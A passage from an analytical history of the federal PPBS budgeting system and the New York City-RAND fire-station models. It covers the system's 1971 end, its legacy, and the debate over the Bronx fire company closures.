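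In 1968 and 1969 GAO and the Budget Bureau surveyed the results. Keith Marvin of GAO and Andrew Rouse of the bureau compiled the findings in *The Status of PPB in Federal Agencies* (1969), a paper for Congress's Joint Economic Committee.

Despite the hiring and training, PPBS and the budget process remained mostly separate. Progress varied considerably among agencies, and the support of the agency head most distinguished those that had advanced. In RAND's terms, the agencies with that support had a client. Elsewhere, analysts wrote memoranda because the Budget Bureau required them, and the person who could have acted on the results had not asked for the analysis.

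The finding about agency heads is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of agencies that differed in many other ways. An agency whose programs were easy to analyze may have produced better studies, which may then have persuaded its head to support the work. The surveys therefore cannot establish whether that support led to better studies or resulted from them. The evidence for the general lack of progress is stronger, partly because the Budget Bureau was reporting on its own project and had little to gain from finding poor results.

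The surveys also measured whether officials used the analysis in their decisions, not whether the public was better off. An agency could choose the worse program by following a study that was wrong, or ignore its analysts and do well. The surveys therefore provide little evidence of how many lives or dollars the studies saved.

GAO's July 1969 report found that agencies struggled to show results partly because more and more federal money went out as grants, and federal control over what recipients did with it was "rather loose and intermittent". A department that paid someone else to run a clinic often could not find out how many patients the clinic treated or whether they recovered.

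Members of Congress raised a different worry, that the assumptions behind an analysis could decide its result. They were right about the choice of interest rate. Analysts compare a future benefit with a present cost by discounting the benefit, which means dividing it by (1 + *r*) once for every year of delay, where *r* is the interest rate. A benefit of $100 million in twenty years is worth 100 ÷ 1.03²⁰, or about $55 million, at 3 percent, but only about $15 million at 10 percent. A project that costs $30 million today would look well worth funding at 3 percent and wasteful at 10. Two agencies using different rates could not compare their projects, and the congressional hearings ended by recommending standard rates.

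Government officials were also lowering their expectations. Jack Carlson, the Budget Bureau's assistant director for program evaluation, pointed out in the same collection of papers that past commitments left little of any year's budget open to choice. He added that planning and budgeting followed different timetables, and that hardly anyone was accountable for what a budget achieved once it was settled. Several agencies warned that no analysis could decide how much to spend on health rather than education. They were right, but Johnson's promise to identify the nation's most urgent goals had seemed to cover that kind of choice.

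### How the requirement ended

At the start of 1971, PPBS still seemed to have a future. Michael White, a management researcher at Northwestern University, wrote that March in *The Impact of Management Science on Political Decision Making* (White, 1971) that agencies were integrating PPBS and related methods into the federal government. He thought much of the hostility to the methods came from their novelty. He suggested that the new calculations might at first add to the old ones and later replace them, and that some duplication was advisable in the meantime.

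The duplication ended three months later. On 21 June 1971 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which had succeeded the Bureau of the Budget the year before, sent the agencies a memorandum with its revised Circular A-11, the standing instructions for preparing a budget. Agencies no longer had to submit multiyear program and financial plans, program memoranda or special studies, or prepare the tables that reconciled their programs with their appropriations. The requirement had lasted just under six years from Johnson's breakfast announcement. The political scientist Allen Schick described its end in *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973).

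The memorandum only removed the obligation to send the paperwork. Agencies could carry on with analysis if their heads found it useful, and there was no law to repeal because Congress had never enacted one for the system as a whole. GAO found that the change attracted "remarkably little comment". Schick thought PPBS had failed mainly because it never became part of how agencies prepared and justified their budgets. The lack of comment supports him, because if officials had been relying on the documents to get their money, someone would have objected to losing them.

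A few people had tried to save it. William Gorham, who had led planning at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), told a congressional hearing in June 1970 that the idea was "absolutely right in concept" and needed patience and more support from Congress and the White House. He had helped build the system, so he was not a neutral judge, but he also predicted, correctly, that the job would need new initials. President Nixon introduced Management by Objectives (MBO) in 1973, under which officials agreed on goals with their superiors and answered for meeting them. President Carter followed in 1977 with Zero-Base Budgeting (ZBB), which required agencies to rank what they could achieve at several levels of funding, including one below the current level.

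### Did PPBS die or change form?

Havens thought PPBS had survived in part. He distinguished its administrative process (the plans, memoranda and crosswalks) from its analytical concept, a rational way of deciding how much public money to spend on what. He accepted most of the criticism of the process and agreed that it had stopped. But the budget staff at OMB and in the agencies had learned that it was useful to ask for costs, benefits, alternatives and the expense in later years, and they began to do so routinely in the ordinary budget. He thought PPBS became effective just as people stopped talking about it as something special, and partly for that reason.

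Havens thought so many people saw only a failure because of what he called the "black box syndrome". Someone has a useful idea for allocating resources but has to oversell it to get it accepted. Officials adopt it and find that the answers are still uncertain. They blame the technique for failing to do things that nobody sensible should have expected, and forget what it did accomplish. Havens insisted that hardly anyone working on PPBS had believed a computer would one day distribute the budget. He found it mind-boggling that anyone could think Lyndon Johnson would have let technicians limit his political freedom, since Johnson wanted information but meant to keep the decisions for himself.

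Others had noticed the overselling while the system was still running. White quoted James Schlesinger's remark that analysts may be "frighteningly candid" about uncertainty, but that the advocates of analysis had needed different tactics. Havens is persuasive about the overselling, though he treats it somewhat too readily as inevitable. An agency head who had heard the President promise precise goals and measured performance had good reason to be disappointed when a memorandum went unread.

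Havens cited the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 as evidence that the concept survived. Under the act, Congress began to set total spending within a single framework, look five years ahead, and arrange for regular information and special studies on the decisions it faced. Havens saw a fifth resemblance in a growing willingness to re-examine existing programs instead of debating only the increase over last year. He admitted that a five-year projection is not a five-year plan. A projection adds up what current decisions will cost, while PPBS was supposed to start from a purpose and identify the programs that would serve it best.

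Congress also had its own reasons for the act, which would have existed without PPBS. Nixon had been refusing to spend money that Congress had appropriated, and members wanted budget figures that did not come from the White House. The act created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gave Congress its own analysts after PPBS had shut it out. PPBS was directly connected to the CBO through the CBO's first director, Alice Rivlin, who had trained in the system and had run HEW's planning and evaluation office at the end of the Johnson administration.

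Almost nothing could count against Havens's larger claim. He traced the analytical concept back to John Stuart Mill and found it again in both MBO and ZBB. If PPBS is any attempt to spend public money rationally, it can't disappear, but it also wasn't new in 1965. It is more useful to ask which particular practices lasted and whether PPBS had much to do with them.

Program evaluation, the study of what existing programs achieve, has the best claim to be a lasting result of PPBS. GAO credits PPBS with a lasting increase in the amount and quality of evaluation in the federal government, and with prompting agencies to reconsider their purposes. GAO's *Historical Perspective and Lessons Learned* (1976) had already described evaluation as serving functions similar to those of PPBS, and noted that a 1970 law had given new emphasis to GAO's own evaluation work. Havens was at GAO too, so all three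 favorable opinions come from one office whose business was analyzing programs. PPBS probably did increase evaluation, but nobody has shown how much less there would have been without Johnson's order.

The same GAO history reports a consensus that none of the four government-wide reforms since 1950 shifted the budget process from items of spending toward results. But the earliest reform, under a 1950 law, led agencies to list their spending by activity in the President's budget, and they were still doing so in 1997 under the name "program activities". Those lists survived because they became part of the document that Congress uses. PPBS had more ambitious categories but kept them in separate documents that OMB could abolish with one memorandum.

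Congress took some of this into account when it passed the Government Performance and Results Act in 1993. Agencies had to consult Congress about their goals, tie their performance plans to the activities already listed in the budget, and test the requirements in pilot projects. The act's schedule ran for seven years.

### The economic style of reasoning

The sociologist Elizabeth Popp Berman agrees with Havens that something important lasted after the paperwork ended, but she is much less pleased about it. Her 2022 book *Thinking Like an Economist* traces the spread of what she calls the economic style of reasoning. In a Niskanen Center interview, *Did Economists Move Democrats to the Right?*, she explained that the term refers to an introductory-course approach to policy, not the research that economists with doctorates do. This approach focuses on choice, incentives, cost-effectiveness,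 tradeoffs, and weighing costs and benefits.

PPBS helped to spread this style by creating jobs for people who reasoned this way. According to Econlib's review of the book, more and more agencies set up internal offices in the 1960s and 1970s that extended economists' influence over policy. These offices needed recruits. According to Jain Family Institute's *Beth Popp Berman*, an account of a talk she gave there, new schools to train policy analysts and new research institutes to hire them made the change last. Gorham became the first president of the Urban Institute, which Johnson had wanted as a RAND for the cities. RAND opened its own graduate school in 1970. The founding dean of Berkeley's new school of public policy was Aaron Wildavsky, who had been the best-known academic critic of PPBS and had written that no one knew how to do it.

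Berman's account also helps explain the 1969 surveys. An agency could make little use of PPBS in its budget and still gain a policy office, a few economists and a habit of asking for cost estimates. The documents stopped in 1971, but agencies were not ordered to dismiss the people who had written them.

Berman's larger argument is that the style narrowed political debate. Princeton University Press, which published her book *Thinking like an Economist*, says the style "continues to dramatically narrow debates over public policy today." Efficiency came to look like a neutral standard, and people who wanted a policy for the sake of equality or rights had to defend it in terms of costs and benefits. Econlib summarizes this part of the book as saying that choosing cost-benefit analysis is itself a value judgment, though it does not look like one. A review in Jotwell stresses that economists appointed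 by Democrats did the most to establish the style, well before Ronald Reagan took office, and Berman does not mainly blame free-market conservatives. Phenomenal World (2022) describes the book as shifting attention from neoliberalism in general to how economic reasoning became part of government institutions.

Clean air law is one of her examples. In 1970 Congress told the new Environmental Protection Agency to set national air-quality standards that would protect public health, without regard to cost. In 1990, to reduce acid rain, it created a market in which power plants could buy and sell permits to emit sulfur dioxide. The question had changed from what people were entitled to breathe to how the country could reduce pollution most cheaply. But sulfur dioxide emissions then fell a long way, and at a lower cost than many had predicted. The economic style changed how people argued about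 pollution, but in this case it is hard to see that the public got less protection as a result.

Havens and Berman disagree most sharply about whether information can be kept apart from decisions. Havens thought it could, because elected leaders would weigh the analysis along with everything else. Berman would answer that analysts have already shaped the choice before it reaches a leader, since they decide which effects to count and which alternatives to cost. The missile example from RAND's handbook supports her, because each of its three weapons came out best under some defensible criterion. White had a good reply for the other side. A government that gives its next dollar to a supersonic airliner instead of an antipoverty program has made a value judgment between the interests of travelers and poor people, even if it refuses to analyze the choice.

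It is harder to say how much of this influence came from PPBS. LPE Project's *What Could Replace the Economic Style?* lists three main areas where the style is found today: the White House's cost-benefit review of regulations, the CBO's estimates of what bills will cost, and the rule that judges mergers and monopolies by their effect on consumers. The CBO has a clear link to the Johnson-era analysts. Antitrust law's link is less clear, since courts never had to prepare a program memorandum, and economists reached them largely through law schools and litigation. Tight budgets and conservative election victories would also have made ambitious programs harder to pass after 1980, however analysts had been trained. A Cato Institute reviewer joked that economists who read the book may be amused to learn how influential they have been.

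Berman argues convincingly that PPBS helped create a profession and gave it a place in government. She has necessarily weaker evidence that this profession narrowed the range of policies the country would consider, because that claim depends on proposals that nobody made.

### The Pentagon looks to civilian agencies

The Defense Department never dropped the system, which it now calls Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE). Complaints about its slowness eventually led Congress to appoint a commission on whether it could keep up with new threats and fast-changing technology. To find ideas the Pentagon could use, RAND studied for the commission how 16 other organizations made their budgets, among them the defense ministries of allied countries, China and Russia. Young, McKernan and colleagues (2024), in *Interdependence, Predictability, and Flexibility*, summarized the last seven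 studies. Six of the 16 organizations were American agencies outside the Pentagon, including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, the successor to HEW. Johnson had told some of these agencies to copy the Pentagon almost sixty years earlier.

The practices it found useful in them had little to do with analysis. The Department of Veterans Affairs receives some of its money a year in advance, so it can keep operating normally when Congress is late with a budget. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has relatively few accounts, so it can move money more easily when priorities change. It can also carry unspent money from one year to the next, which gives it less reason to rush its spending in September. Young and colleagues suggested that the Pentagon ask Congress for similar freedoms. The five allied countries in the same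 group put more weight on predictable funding than on speed, and none of them had the delayed budgets and threatened shutdowns that disrupt planning in the United States.

The commission went further in its final report in March 2024 and recommended replacing PPBE with a new Defense Resourcing System. A civilian budget officer in 1967 would have recognized many of the problems it was trying to fix. The Pentagon can plan by purpose over five years, but Congress still votes its money mostly one year at a time, through separate accounts for research, purchasing and operations. A program manager whose new software doesn't fit neatly into any of those accounts has to work out which one can fund it.

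## What happened when the models reached city services?

New York City used systems analysis to decide which fire companies to close, while federal agencies mostly used it to prepare documents. Mayor John Lindsay, who took office in 1966, hired about 50 analysts and administrators to reform the city government. His budget director, Frederick Hayes, also wanted a research institute, because crime, drug use, fire alarms and garbage were all increasing rapidly. He asked the Ford Foundation to fund one, without success, and then went to RAND, which was looking for domestic work. The first contracts began in 1968 and covered fire, police, housing and health. RAND and the city formally established the New York City-RAND Institute in 1969.

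Lindsay and Hayes were willing clients, but they had hired RAND without consulting the agencies it would study. Green and Kolesar (2004), in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, recall that some officials took the researchers for City Hall's spies. The city's unions called the researchers efficiency experts with stopwatches. Abraham Beame, the comptroller, had lost the mayoral election to Lindsay, and he thought professors at the city's own university could do any worthwhile work for less money. Kolesar worked on the fire project himself, so the paper is an insider's history. Green and Kolesar attribute the project's progress partly to the fire chief, John O'Hagan, who saw the analysts as allies in making changes he already wanted.

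### Why a second engine did not help

Fire alarms in the city rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the number of fire companies (crews with their own engine or ladder truck) hardly changed. Some companies were answering more than 8,000 alarms a year, nearly one an hour around the clock. The department asked RAND for a better communications system. The analysts found that the existing system was congested, but they persuaded the department to study where it stationed companies and how many it sent to each alarm. They rode to fires, slept in firehouses, and spent months cleaning up five years of punch-card alarm records that nobody had analyzed.

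One of the analysts' best findings concerned Engine 82 in the Bronx, the busiest company in the city. In July 1967 the department put a second company, Engine 85, in the same firehouse and expected this to halve Engine 82's work. In 1968 Engine 82 was still the busiest company, and Engine 85 was the second busiest. Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe quotes the analysts' explanation in *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*. Dispatchers had orders to send three engines and two ladder trucks if that many were free, and as few as one of each if not. Engine 85 therefore mostly joined responses that would otherwise have had fewer companies, many of them to trash fires and false alarms. The department adopted "adaptive response", sending fewer companies at first to some alarms and more if the fire turned out to be serious.

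The analysts tested such changes on a computer because experiments with real fire protection could kill people. In *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, Carter and Ignall (1970) openly discussed replacing global measures of performance (deaths, injuries and damage) with internal ones, such as how quickly companies arrived and how often they were free. The analysts therefore knew that response time was a proxy.

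### The square-root law

Kolesar wanted a general rule to replace separate calculations for every proposal. Edward Blum, who led the project, told him at once that response distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of fire companies, because "distance is the square root of area". If *n* companies are spread evenly over an area *A*, each covers *A*/*n*, and distances within that patch grow with its width, which is proportional to the square root of its area. A city therefore needs four times as many companies to halve the average distance. Kolesar and Blum checked the rule against theory, simulations and measurements in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances* (1973).

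Suppose a district has 16 fire companies and the city cuts them to 12. If all are always free, the average distance to a fire rises by a factor of √(16/12), or about 15 percent. But a company already at a fire can't answer the next alarm. If six are busy at any time, the cut reduces the free companies from ten to six, and the distance rises by a factor of √(10/6), or about 29 percent, almost twice the increase.

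The analysts did not overlook this. Kolesar (1975), in *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times*, made travel time depend on *A*/(*n* − *λES*), where *λ* is the number of alarms per hour and *ES* is the total time that companies spend on each one. Six alarms an hour, each taking one company-hour, keep six companies busy. The hidden assumption is that whoever uses the formula knows what the workload will be after the closures:

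| District | Companies | Busy | Free | Change in average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the closures | 16 | 6 | 10 | – |
| After, with the same workload | 12 | 6 | 6 | +29% |
| After, with a third more alarms | 12 | 8 | 4 | +58% |
| After, with a third less company time per alarm | 12 | 4 | 8 | +12% |

Adaptive response could move a district toward the last row, so the department had good reason to combine it with closures. A wave of fires would move the district toward the third row. Closures could also add to the workload, because a fire that grows before an engine arrives keeps companies busy longer.

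Using the average number of free companies in the formula can also understate the average distance. Suppose two companies are free half the time and ten are free the other half. The average is six, but the average distance is about 25 percent greater than the formula gives for six, because having few companies free lengthens the distance more than having many free shortens it. Kolesar and Blum's approximation works well when the number of free companies varies less than this. In *Using Simulation to Develop and Validate Analytic Models*, Ignall, Kolesar and Walker (1978) defended checking such simple formulas against detailed simulations.

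### Choosing where to cut

The formula predicts distances, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good set of distances. The department divided the city into 21 regions and classified each by one of seven types of fire hazard. It then used a RAND model to find regions where fire companies arrived faster than in other regions of the same type, and looked there for companies to remove.

This rule tends to take companies from the places with the most fires. Thomson (2012), writing in the magazine Fire Engineering, explains that when the department was growing it put new companies where fires were frequent, which shortened response times there. When it needed to save money, the short response times made those same places look overprovided. A hypothetical pair of districts shows how much depends on the criterion. They have equal areas and the same type of hazard, but the busy one has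 six times as many alarms:

| Way of dividing 25 companies | Busy district | Quiet district |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 16 (10 free) | 9 (8 free) |
| Equal average distance in both | 15 (9 free) | 10 (9 free) |
| Shortest average distance over all alarms | 20 (14 free) | 5 (4 free) |

To make the distances equal, the city must move one company out of the busy district, but to make the average response to an alarm as short as possible, it must move four in. Both answers follow from the square-root law. Equality is a reasonable aim, since a family in a quiet suburb needs an engine just as badly when its house is on fire. But choosing between the two aims is a political decision about who should bear the risk, and the formula doesn't settle it. Kenneth Rider, another member of the team, published a model in 1976 that let managers choose a balance between them, but by then the department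 had carried out several rounds of closures.

### The closures

In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its roughly 375 fire companies and relocated seven others. In *Why the Bronx burned (Joe Flood 2010)*, reposted by SysCoI in 2019, the journalist Joe Flood wrote that RAND had recommended 13 closings and seven openings. He was probably describing the same plan and counting each relocation as both a closing and an opening. Residents and the president of the firefighters' union sued. According to the federal court's decision in *Maye v. Lindsay* (1972), two of the disbanded companies and five of the relocated ones were in poor areas. The plan would reduce the number of engines serving Harlem, the South Bronx and Bedford-Stuyvesant from 72 to 67. The judge refused to stop it, though he thought the plaintiffs had raised a substantial question about discrimination.

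Beame became mayor in 1974, when the city was in a severe budget crisis. His administration announced eight more closures that November. In *Towns v. Beame* (1974), the plaintiffs argued that racial minorities made up at least 90 percent of the population in seven of the eight affected areas. The judge doubted that figure but accepted it for the sake of argument. He ruled for the city because it had chosen which companies to close "solely upon the neutral, non-racial, scientific and empirical data". Beame won the case partly with reports from the institute he had opposed as comptroller. The judge took the data to be neutral and did not ask whether equal response times were the right aim.

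More closures followed, and from 1975 the department also used a "firehouse-siting model". It calculated travel times to every alarm box before and after a proposed closure, so that officials could find the company whose loss would increase travel times least. Green and Kolesar report that by 1978 the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies. Other writers give totals of about 35, depending on how they treat relocations and special units. Some of the moves were trivial. For example, one Bronx ladder company closed in 1972 and reopened under a new number at the same address. Wolfe counts ten companies gained and five lost in the Bronx from 1965 to 1977, but this includes companies the department added in the late 1960s to deal with the rise in alarms.

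The data behind these decisions included extensive alarm records, but nobody in the department knew how fast its engines traveled. The analysts sent out stopwatches, and firefighters threw some of them against firehouse walls. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, two epidemiologists who became the project's most persistent critics, examined the resulting sample. It covered about 2,000 trips by 15 units, according to *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017), an excerpt from their 1998 book. Eleven of the units were in Lower Manhattan, none was in the Bronx, and none was an engine. Later tests in other cities supported the travel-time formula, so the sample may have been good enough for estimating speed, but it couldn't show what a slower response would do to a crowded tenement.

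Wallace and Wallace also object that the analysts assumed the workload instead of measuring it. The analysts set the off-peak alarm rate at 40 percent of the peak rate, and they assumed that each alarm received two engines and two ladder trucks when the standard was still three engines. The complaint about engines is doubtful after August 1972, when the department reduced the initial response to two engines, according to the city's sworn statement in *Maye v. Lindsay*. The complaint about the alarm rate is more serious, because a wrong figure for the workload makes closures in busy districts look safer than they are.

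### What happened to the fires

Wolfe collected the number of fires in buildings from the department's annual reports:

| | 1969 | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 | 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city | 47,492 | 54,957 | 56,810 | 50,941 | 44,670 |
| Bronx | 10,937 | 13,738 | 13,996 | 12,120 | 10,054 |

Building fires rose by 20 percent in the city and 28 percent in the Bronx from 1969 to 1976. By 1978 both counts had fallen below their 1969 levels, although most of the closed fire companies had not reopened. This drop is hard to explain if the closures were the main cause of the fires, but it doesn't show that the closures had no effect, because the Bronx had fewer buildings by then.

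Civilian deaths went from 310 in 1970 to 245 in 1975 and 289 in 1976. Wolfe argues that the fatality rate did not rise, citing a study that found 5.4 deaths per thousand building fires from 1972 to 1978, compared with 6.1 from 1958 to 1971. This is weak evidence that fire protection did not get worse, because more of the later fires were in vacant buildings, where few people die. The effect on response times is even less clear. City officials told local politicians that response times would hardly change, but they based this on the model's calculations rather than on measurements.

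### Who or what burned the Bronx?

The case against the models takes two forms. The Wallaces argue that the cuts set off an epidemic: fires that companies were slow to control destroyed housing, people crowded into neighboring buildings or left, landlords abandoned more property, and the fires spread. They also call the closures part of "planned shrinkage", a policy of withdrawing services from poor neighborhoods so that people would leave. In his 2010 book *The Fires*, Flood describes good intentions gone wrong. He blames O'Hagan's ambition and RAND's reliance on response time, which he thinks the analysts chose because it was easy to measure.

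The charge of intent is the weakest part of the Wallaces' case. Roger Starr, the city's housing commissioner, publicly proposed planned shrinkage in 1976, after the most disputed closures. The Wallaces say the policy was already in effect, but the judge in *Towns v. Beame* noted that the plaintiffs had not accused the city of bad faith. The Wallaces also quote a memo in which Edward Ignall, one of the analysts, asked what a minute of response time was worth and proposed comparing distances with actual fire damage. They take the memo as proof that the team knew its work was unethical. It reads more like a researcher's attempt to test his proxy, though the city went ahead with the closures before anyone had answered his question.

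*Fire Severity and Response Distance*, a RAND study, found that in buildings that were not fireproof, the share of fires already serious when companies arrived typically rose by about 5 percent for each extra mile. A closure that added a fifth of a mile would therefore raise that share by only about 1 percent, which suggests that losing a single nearby company usually made little difference. The finding does not cover the nights that worried the Wallaces, when so many companies were out that a second fire had to wait.

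Wallace and Wallace (1980), in *Rand-HUD Fire Models*, attacked a paper on the spread of the models to other cities. Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues (1980), in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, complained that the Wallaces were repeating old allegations and that the paper they attacked barely mentioned New York. Green and Kolesar later gave a fuller defense, writing that the mayor's office demanded the cuts and the models only helped to find the least harmful ones, while other considerations, "some overtly political", also affected the choice. The analysts had proposed a less painful way to save money, with more companies on duty in the evening, when alarms peaked, and fewer at other times, but the firefighters' union blocked it.

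This defense works better for the later closures than for those of 1972. The budget was tightening in 1972, but the city presented that year's plan as a way to equalize and improve protection. In its 1974 application for a professional prize, the team reported savings of $5 million a year on a budget of $375 million and listed the 1972 closures among the decisions its research had influenced.

The rise in fires nevertheless began well before the closures, and it had other causes. The Wallaces themselves date the contagious pattern to 1968. According to Temple University (2025), the historian Bench Ansfield argues that landlords set the most destructive fires to collect insurance. A 1968 federal law had encouraged states to offer insurance to owners whom private companies turned down, and these "FAIR plans" often paid more than a building in a declining neighborhood was worth. *The Bronx Is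 Burning* (Ellen, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in 26 cities. It compared neighborhoods that private insurers had left with those where they had stayed, before and after 1968, in states with and without early FAIR plans. The affected neighborhoods lost an average of 313 prewar homes per census tract, about 30 percent of the 1950 housing stock.

That is much better evidence of cause than anyone has produced for the fire closures. But it doesn't rule out that the closures also had an effect in New York, because insurers had withdrawn from the South Bronx and northern Brooklyn, where the city also removed fire companies. Simply comparing neighborhoods that lost companies with those that kept them would not help much, since the city made many of its cuts where fires were already frequent. The closures also coincided with a much larger loss of firefighters. According to Wolfe,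 the department's workforce fell by 19 percent during the fiscal crisis, while the number of companies fell by only 7 percent. In 1975 the city also cut the standard engine crew from five to four.

Some popular accounts claim far more than this evidence supports. Flood's publisher says the fires displaced more than 600,000 people, "all thanks to" the withdrawal of fire protection. Harvard Magazine's *Joe Flood '04 writes about "The Fires"* (2010) changes the figure to roughly 600,000 homes lost. Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx* says the Bronx, the worst-hit borough, lost about 100,000 homes to arson and abandonment combined between 1970 and 1981.

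The models clearly influenced which fire companies closed, and they helped the city defend its choices in court. Some fires in busy districts probably did more damage as a result, but nobody has shown how many. It is far from certain that poor districts would have done better without the models. Wallace and Wallace report that the companies the city later reopened were mostly in mixed neighborhoods with enough political influence to fight back. If politicians had chosen the closures without a formula, those neighborhoods would have had the same advantage from the start.

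### The institute's other work

The institute closed in September 1975. It had never built a base of support outside the mayor's office. Some of its work was useful. When a large fire emptied several neighboring firehouses, dispatchers had to decide which distant companies should move in to cover for them. Kolesar and Warren Walker wrote a program that suggested these moves, and the department used it many times a day at the height of the fire wave. In its history of RAND, INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, also credits the institute with helping to change rent control and improve water quality in Jamaica Bay.

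The police project achieved less. Its analysts found that the number of patrol cars on duty did not follow the hourly pattern of calls for help, just as the number of fire companies did not follow that of alarms. Senior police officials never seriously considered the new schedules, and the police union defeated them in court, though the department did start a small evening shift for volunteers. A later model for dividing patrol cars among precincts did much better, and more than 40 American police departments obtained it. *Implementation of Emergency Service Deployment Models in Operating Agencies* (Chaiken, 1977) reports that over half of the agencies that acquired the institute's deployment models used them. ISO, which rates fire protection for insurers, still estimates travel times with RAND's equation, according to MTAS's guide for local officials in Tennessee, *Estimating the Travel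 Time of Fire Apparatus*.

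## Why did the transfer mostly fail?

New York City hired one institute to study its fire and police departments, and fire officials used far more of the work than police officials did. Results also differed among federal agencies, though Johnson had given them all the same order. These contrasts help test explanations of what went wrong. A cause that affected every agency equally might explain why results were generally poor, but not why some agencies did better than others. A cause that was just as strong in the Pentagon can't explain why the Pentagon kept PPBS and the civilian agencies dropped it.

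### Wildavsky and the missing preparation

In *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969), Aaron Wildavsky argued that Defense was a bad model for the rest of the government. RAND's analysts had spent years on defense problems before anyone asked them to help run a budget. By 1961 they had a shared vocabulary and the beginnings of a theory, and McNamara understood their studies and wanted more of them. The armed services already made long-range plans, so the reformers mainly had to add costs to the planning. Most civilian agencies had few planners and no comparable research, yet the Bureau of the Budget asked them to describe and analyze everything they did.

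Wildavsky also claimed that nobody knew how to do program budgeting at all. He thought that telling an agency to adopt it amounted to telling it to find better policies, and that there was no formula for doing that. He wanted to end the "shotgun marriage" of analysis and budgeting so that good analysts could concentrate on a few important problems.

White called Wildavsky's claim that nobody knew how to do PPBS "both inaccurate and trivial". The Defense Department and several large corporations had used PPBS before 1965, and several civilian agencies had used early versions. Wildavsky had also given no criteria for judging whether it was done properly.

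Wildavsky went further in 1978, in a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Has program budgeting failed the world over?* He wrote that program budgeting had failed everywhere because it requires people to relate causes to consequences in all important areas of policy, which no one can do. He added that it makes mistakes harder to correct. An agency whose budget is divided into items like salaries and supplies can shift those resources to a more promising activity, but if the money is budgeted for an objective, the agency can't easily drop the objective without also dropping the office it funds.

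This argument doesn't fit the Pentagon well. *Reform of the Planning, Programming, Budgeting System, and Management Control* (Jones and McCaffery, 2005) describes how Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld simplified the system between 2001 and 2004 and matched its schedule to presidential terms. A procedure that nobody could carry out is unlikely to have lasted forty years in so large a department. Wildavsky was probably right that no one can do the ideal version, in which every program is compared with every other. But the Pentagon couldn't do it either, so this doesn't explain why civilian agencies did worse. His comparison of what the Pentagon and the civilian agencies had at the start is much more useful.

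Charles Lindblom, an economist and political scientist at Yale, objected more broadly to comprehensive analysis. He thought officials do better by comparing a few options that differ only slightly from current policy, because nobody can examine everything. White answered that the full sequence of objectives, alternatives and consequences is still a useful checklist for finding what a study has left out. He also pointed out that small steps had led the country into its farm programs, urban renewal and the Vietnam War. This is a fair reply, but it defends careful thinking in general more than it defends Bulletin 66-3.

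### Schlesinger's forecast

In June 1967, less than two years after Johnson's order, James Schlesinger, then at RAND, predicted much of what followed. In *Systems Analysis and the Political Process*, Schlesinger (1967) called the Pentagon "an abnormally easy place" to apply the new methods. A 1958 law had given the Secretary of Defense enough authority to impose his will on the Army, Navy and Air Force, which had no real way to resist if the president supported him. Most defense budget decisions stayed inside one department, and they seldom affected services that voters used themselves.

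A civilian secretary was more like "a weak feudal overlord" trying to control his barons. Many departments had absorbed older bureaus that kept their own traditions and their own supporters in Congress. The best solution also often involved several departments. Six federal agencies had a major part in managing natural resources, among them the Army Corps of Engineers, the National Park Service and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built dams in the West. An analyst could work out the best use of a river valley, but no single official could order all the agencies to follow the plan.

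Schlesinger also thought that PPBS conflicted with the way politicians win support. Analysts want to know a program's full cost before it starts, but politicians do better by announcing many programs while they are still cheap, which Johnson was very good at. Analysts also look at results, while much of the pressure on politicians comes from people who want to keep a particular dam, office or subsidy.

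Congress had already tried a small part of PPBS. A 1956 law required five-year cost estimates for new programs, but by 1967 it had no practical effect. Adding up five years of costs requires no theory of health or poverty, so ignorance is an unlikely reason for this failure. Schlesinger blamed politics, though he offered no detailed history of the law. He told an old story about a farmer who turns down a technique that would raise his output by 10 percent because he already farms only half as well as he knows how. Schlesinger thought that in many areas officials knew where the waste was but lacked the power to remove it.

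Schlesinger's claim that the military was politically weak is doubtful. He knew that it contradicted President Eisenhower's warning about the "military-industrial complex", and in reply he pointed to what McNamara had done to the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's bomber and missile force. McNamara's successful opposition to the B-70 bomber also supports the claim. But Schlesinger named one exception, the closing of obsolete military bases, which took major political courage because it affected well-organized interests. McNamara had the same analysts throughout, but found it much harder to act when the people who stood to lose had strong support in Congress.

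Schlesinger still gave systems analysis "two and a half cheers". He expected it to take years to have a significant influence in many agencies, but he thought it would gradually change how officials understood their own work. He also thought it would show what favored programs cost, which would put their supporters on the defensive even if the programs survived. Havens reported something close to this ten years later, and Schlesinger deserves more credit for predicting it than the people who explained the failure afterward.

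### Budgets, wicked problems and poor execution

Allen Schick saw a mismatch between analysis and budgeting. In *Systems Politics and Systems Budgeting* (1969), he described ordinary budgeting as bargaining, in which people accept the result because everyone had a chance to press a claim. Under PPBS, they were supposed to judge spending by what it achieved. A budget office also needs a figure for every program by a fixed date, while an analyst may need two years to find out whether one program works. Members of Congress had little reason to help. White cites the political scientist Richard Fenno, who found that they often rejected budget reforms because they didn't expect them to be useful in their jobs.

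The Pentagon also had a mismatch between its programs and its budget accounts. Congress still voted defense money through the old accounts, so McNamara's staff had to translate between them and the new programs. But McNamara made his main decisions about programs and then had his staff convert them into a budget, which few civilian agency heads did. Schick identified where PPBS broke down, but the cause was what civilian agency heads wanted and were able to do.

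Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, thought the trouble lay in the problems themselves. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), they called social problems "wicked" and contrasted them with "tame" ones, such as solving an equation. Nobody can fully state a wicked problem before working on a solution, because each description already favors some remedy. If poverty means low income, the obvious remedy is money, and if it means a lack of skills, the remedy is training. Planners never finish solving a wicked problem, and they have no final test of whether they succeeded. They also can't experiment freely, since a city that builds a freeway to see how it works can't easily undo it. Rittel and Webber criticized the systems approach of the military and space programs because it assumed that people could understand a problem before they began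 to solve it.

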